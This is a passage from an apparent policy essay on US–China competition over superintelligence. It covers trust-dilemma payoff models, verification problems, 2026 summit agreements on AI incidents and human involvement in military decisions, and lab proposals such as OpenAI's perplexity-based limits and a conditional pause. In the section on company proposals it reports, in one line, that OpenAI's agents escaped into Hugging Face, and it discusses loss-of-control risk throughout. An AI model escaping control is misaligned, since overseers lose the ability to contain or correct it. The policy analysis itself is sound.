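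Controls could also make it harder to agree on safety. Washington announced its latest restrictions on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the meeting still produced a promise of limited cooperation on AI. This suggests that controls and talks can coexist, but such a vague promise is weak evidence that controls wouldn't hinder a serious agreement.

### Whether both countries could hold back

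Katzke and Futerman explain why a government might race even though it knows the danger. Suppose the US government believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the US doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence because the risk of not building it seems greater.

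For humanity as a whole, the answer depends on how good the world would be if nobody built superintelligence for now. Building it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on the earlier scale. If China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, holding back would be better as long as a world without superintelligence was worth more than about 0.79. An agreement that made China less likely to build it would lower that threshold.

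People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

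If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth 10q to the United States and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent, so the United States needs very little trust in China to prefer it.

How much trust is needed depends largely on the payoffs, however. If racing alone were worth 9 and racing together were worth 5, each side would still prefer that both held back, but it would need to be at least 83 percent sure that the other would do so. If racing alone were worth more than 10, trust wouldn't help, because each side would race even if it knew that the other had stopped. Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, calls the contest a "suicide race" in which both sides lose if either finishes. People who think a winner could probably stay in control of superintelligence see the contest as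 much closer to a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement is mostly about how dangerous superintelligence is, and only partly about whether Beijing keeps its promises.

Each country would also need a way to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that this is possible because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That argument has become harder to defend since they made it in December 2024, because leading labs now use the models they sell to the public in their own research. An inspector would have to judge what a data centre was doing as well as whether it existed. Inspectors with that much access might also learn how to build the models.

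Even an imperfect agreement could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer. If an agreement cut the chance of losing control from 20 to 10 percent, it would be worth having unless Chinese cheating raised the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 percent to more than about 38 percent. If it cut the chance of losing control by only one percentage point, it would do more harm than good if cheating raised the chance of a Chinese lead by more than about three points.

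### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The agreements between the two governments so far are modest and require little of either side. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Their governments then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence". The Chinese statement, however, calls it AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

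Some people compare the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It could carry warnings about escaped AI and keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), in mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported that, days after the September summit, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies.

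Officials nonetheless discussed making AI cooperation one of the results of the next meeting between Xi and Trump, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

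Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more specific account from Bessent, who said the leaders agreed that AI should not take major military action on its own and that a human should always be involved.

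This appears to go further than the agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a human who approves hundreds of targets a day would still count as "involved", and neither Trump nor Bessent described any way for one country to check that the other is complying. The promise also concerns how armies use AI, so it wouldn't stop a lab from building a system that nobody could control. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, suggested on 24 November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a model, which would address loss of control more directly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

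### What the companies have proposed

According to mtslive's *America First*, the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July made coordinated "pacing" of AI a popular idea. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for labs to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would change over time, and labs would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one.

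To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. More generally, perplexity is

e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. One number that any lab can calculate would make it easier to compare companies. But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and labs could manipulate it. A limit on it could also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which makes models better at tasks in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

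Publishing such scores could encourage more risk-taking. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities, partly because a team that knows it is only just behind is tempted to cut corners. Proof that a rival has stopped at an agreed limit should reduce risk-taking, so scores are most useful together with a limit that outsiders can check.

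In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Downes (2026) dismisses OpenAI's plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be fair if each company could decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough, but less fair if someone outside the company could refuse permission.

Amodei has moved in a similar direction. In his June 2026 essay on policy, he announced that Anthropic was publishing a draft law on testing the most advanced models and planned to give it substantial financial backing. In September he joined others in calling for a slower pace. But an American law wouldn't bind a lab in Beijing, and a lab that stopped alone would soon fall behind. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, one lab's report therefore proposes a pause only if leading labs in several countries stop together and can verify that the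 others have stopped. In practice, both the United States and China would have to take part.

| Agreement or proposal | What it commits anyone to | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China statements, September | Holding talks and setting up a channel for incidents | A definition of an incident and a duty to report one |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November | A human role in major military action, by Bessent's account, and undefined "minimum guardrails" | A way to check, and any limit on what labs build |
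| OpenAI's limits, November | No fixed limit | Actual thresholds, an outside judge and other labs' agreement |
| Anthropic's draft law on testing | Money from Anthropic to support it | A vote in Congress, and any hold over Chinese labs |
| Conditional pause | Nothing until labs in several countries join | Chinese and American participation, and a way to verify it |

None of these yet requires any lab in either country to stop or slow down. The incident channel might slightly reduce the chance of losing control in the formula and has almost no downside, so it is worth having even if China rarely uses it. A verified pause could reduce that chance far more, but if only American labs paused, a Chinese lead would become more likely.
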